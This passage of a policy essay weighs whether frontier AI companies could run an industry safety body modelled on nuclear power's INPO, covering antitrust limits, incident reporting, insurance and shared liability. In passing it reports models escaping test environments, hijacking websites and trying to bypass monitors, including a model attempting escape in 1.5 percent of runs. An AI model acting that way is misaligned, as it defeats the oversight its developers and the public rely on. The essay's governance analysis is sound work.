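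An agreement to delay or withhold a model would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. Companies cannot defend it simply by saying they were trying to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe work. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported him. If they had signed a private agreement to slow down, they might have been sued. They would not face that risk if Congress imposed the same limit on all of them.

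Antitrust law could also weaken the club's strongest penalty, excluding a member. If three dominant AI companies expelled a smaller rival from a body it needed to belong to in order to sell its models, the rival could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He might be wrong about their motives, but large companies can afford audits and tests that a small one would struggle to pay for.

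A FINRA-style body would have an advantage here because Congress could authorise it and a federal agency could check that its rules did not simply protect its biggest members. OpenAI asks for a more limited change: legal certainty that developers may share threat intelligence, test methods, lessons from incidents and good practice. This would reduce the legal risk of joining a reporting club but would give the club no power over its members.

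### Many incidents, few agreed standards

Peer reviewers need to know what good work looks like. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. It also sets out three tiers for test results, which companies might publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. But Khan points out that developers have no agreed methods for measuring some of the most serious dangers, including loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development.

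INPO began without a complete set of standards and developed its criteria with the companies it inspected. AI companies could do the same, but a test for one generation of models may be useless for the next, whereas a pump or valve may stay in use for decades. Even after a detailed review, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk in Anthropic's models.

AI developers have plenty of events to study. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to bypass monitors. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would count as near misses.

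In some ways AI is better suited to learning from near misses than nuclear power or rail. Computers can record every step a model takes, and a company can rerun another company's test on its own model to see whether it has the same weakness, whereas nobody can safely repeat the Davis-Besse leak at another reactor. But models that try to bypass their monitors may leave gaps in the record, and the companies do not yet know how many incidents they have missed.

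The raw number of incidents is a poor guide to which company is safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. If two companies had models with that same rate, and one ran 10,000 such tests while the other ran 200,000, the first would record about 150 attempts and the second about 3,000, only because it ran more tests. A club that ranked members by their totals would therefore discourage testing, much as poor inspections discourage tanker crews from reporting faults.

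Companies also need to agree on which events to report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review that is generally optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety regulation, relays Ortega's advice that developers decide this in advance. The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow legal duties to report serious incidents, with voluntary sharing for near misses. It warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report to the government. The concern is reasonable, but the proposal also suits the companies, since it would let them decide which near misses to share.

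### No insurer to raise the price

AI companies have no common insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a young market in which some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks while specialists and start-ups try to fill the gap. Insurers that exclude these risks have no reason to inspect them.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that AI companies should have to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to judge risk accurately. If an auditor hired by a developer is too lenient, it loses nothing directly, except perhaps its reputation. Shipowners also choose and pay their classification societies, and the White House accord gives AI companies a similar choice of auditor.

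Another approach is to make the companies pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for shared liability that would give rivals a reason to monitor one another and cooperate on safety. Suppose the accident in the invented example leaves $20 billion in claims that the company at fault cannot pay. If the other four had to split the bill equally, each would pay $5 billion, turning its $1 billion gain into a $4 billion loss.

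AI companies are unlikely to volunteer to share the cost of each other's accidents, because a careful developer would be promising to pay for a reckless one. Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies belonged to the scheme, what counted as an accident and how to treat a foreign developer with no assets in the country. Nuclear operators accepted shared payments under a law that also limited their total liability. AI companies might demand a similar limit, which would weaken their incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

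### A useful supplement or a reason to delay regulation?

The first argument for a club of AI developers is that they know more about their systems than the government, which, Khan notes, lacks their access to models, their methods and their talent. Engineers from rival companies understand how such systems fail, and borrowing them for a few weeks would be quicker than building a federal inspectorate from nothing. A developer's staff might also tell these engineers things they would hide from an official who could fine the company.

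Some of the advice would probably save developers more than it cost to follow. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes could prevent some of what made the Hugging Face incident look so dangerous. A club that told every developer about such fixes within days could prevent harm without having to force anyone to act. INPO also began modestly and gained its ratings, insurance link and stronger measures over several years. Waiting until every condition is right could leave the industry without a club when one is most needed.

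The argument against an AI peer-sharing body is that the companies might present a weak body as a strong one. Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. An AI body could similarly persuade the public and Congress that somebody was in charge, which could remove the pressure that might have led to binding rules. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, objects to relying on the companies in this way. OpenAI itself accepts in a policy paper that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

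A comparison by the research organisation RAND gives this objection some support. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems that enforce security standards in American industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, and interviewed experts. They rated government-enforced standards high for both security and likely compliance, an industry certification scheme medium-low, and self-regulation with voluntary government help low. These ratings are judgements about a hypothetical future and concern security more than other kinds of safety, but their ranking fits INPO's experience at Peach Bottom.

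Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, have many near misses to learn from and depend on public trust. However, they lack the conditions that give INPO power over reluctant members. They have no common insurer or settled regulator, and one company's accident may benefit its rivals. The evidence therefore favours sharing incidents through an industry body now, but gives little reason to expect that body to discipline its members without legal backing. The Frontier Model Forum could start by extending its information-sharing agreement to cover companies' own mistakes and letting an outside body report each year on how many of these its members had disclosed and fixed.
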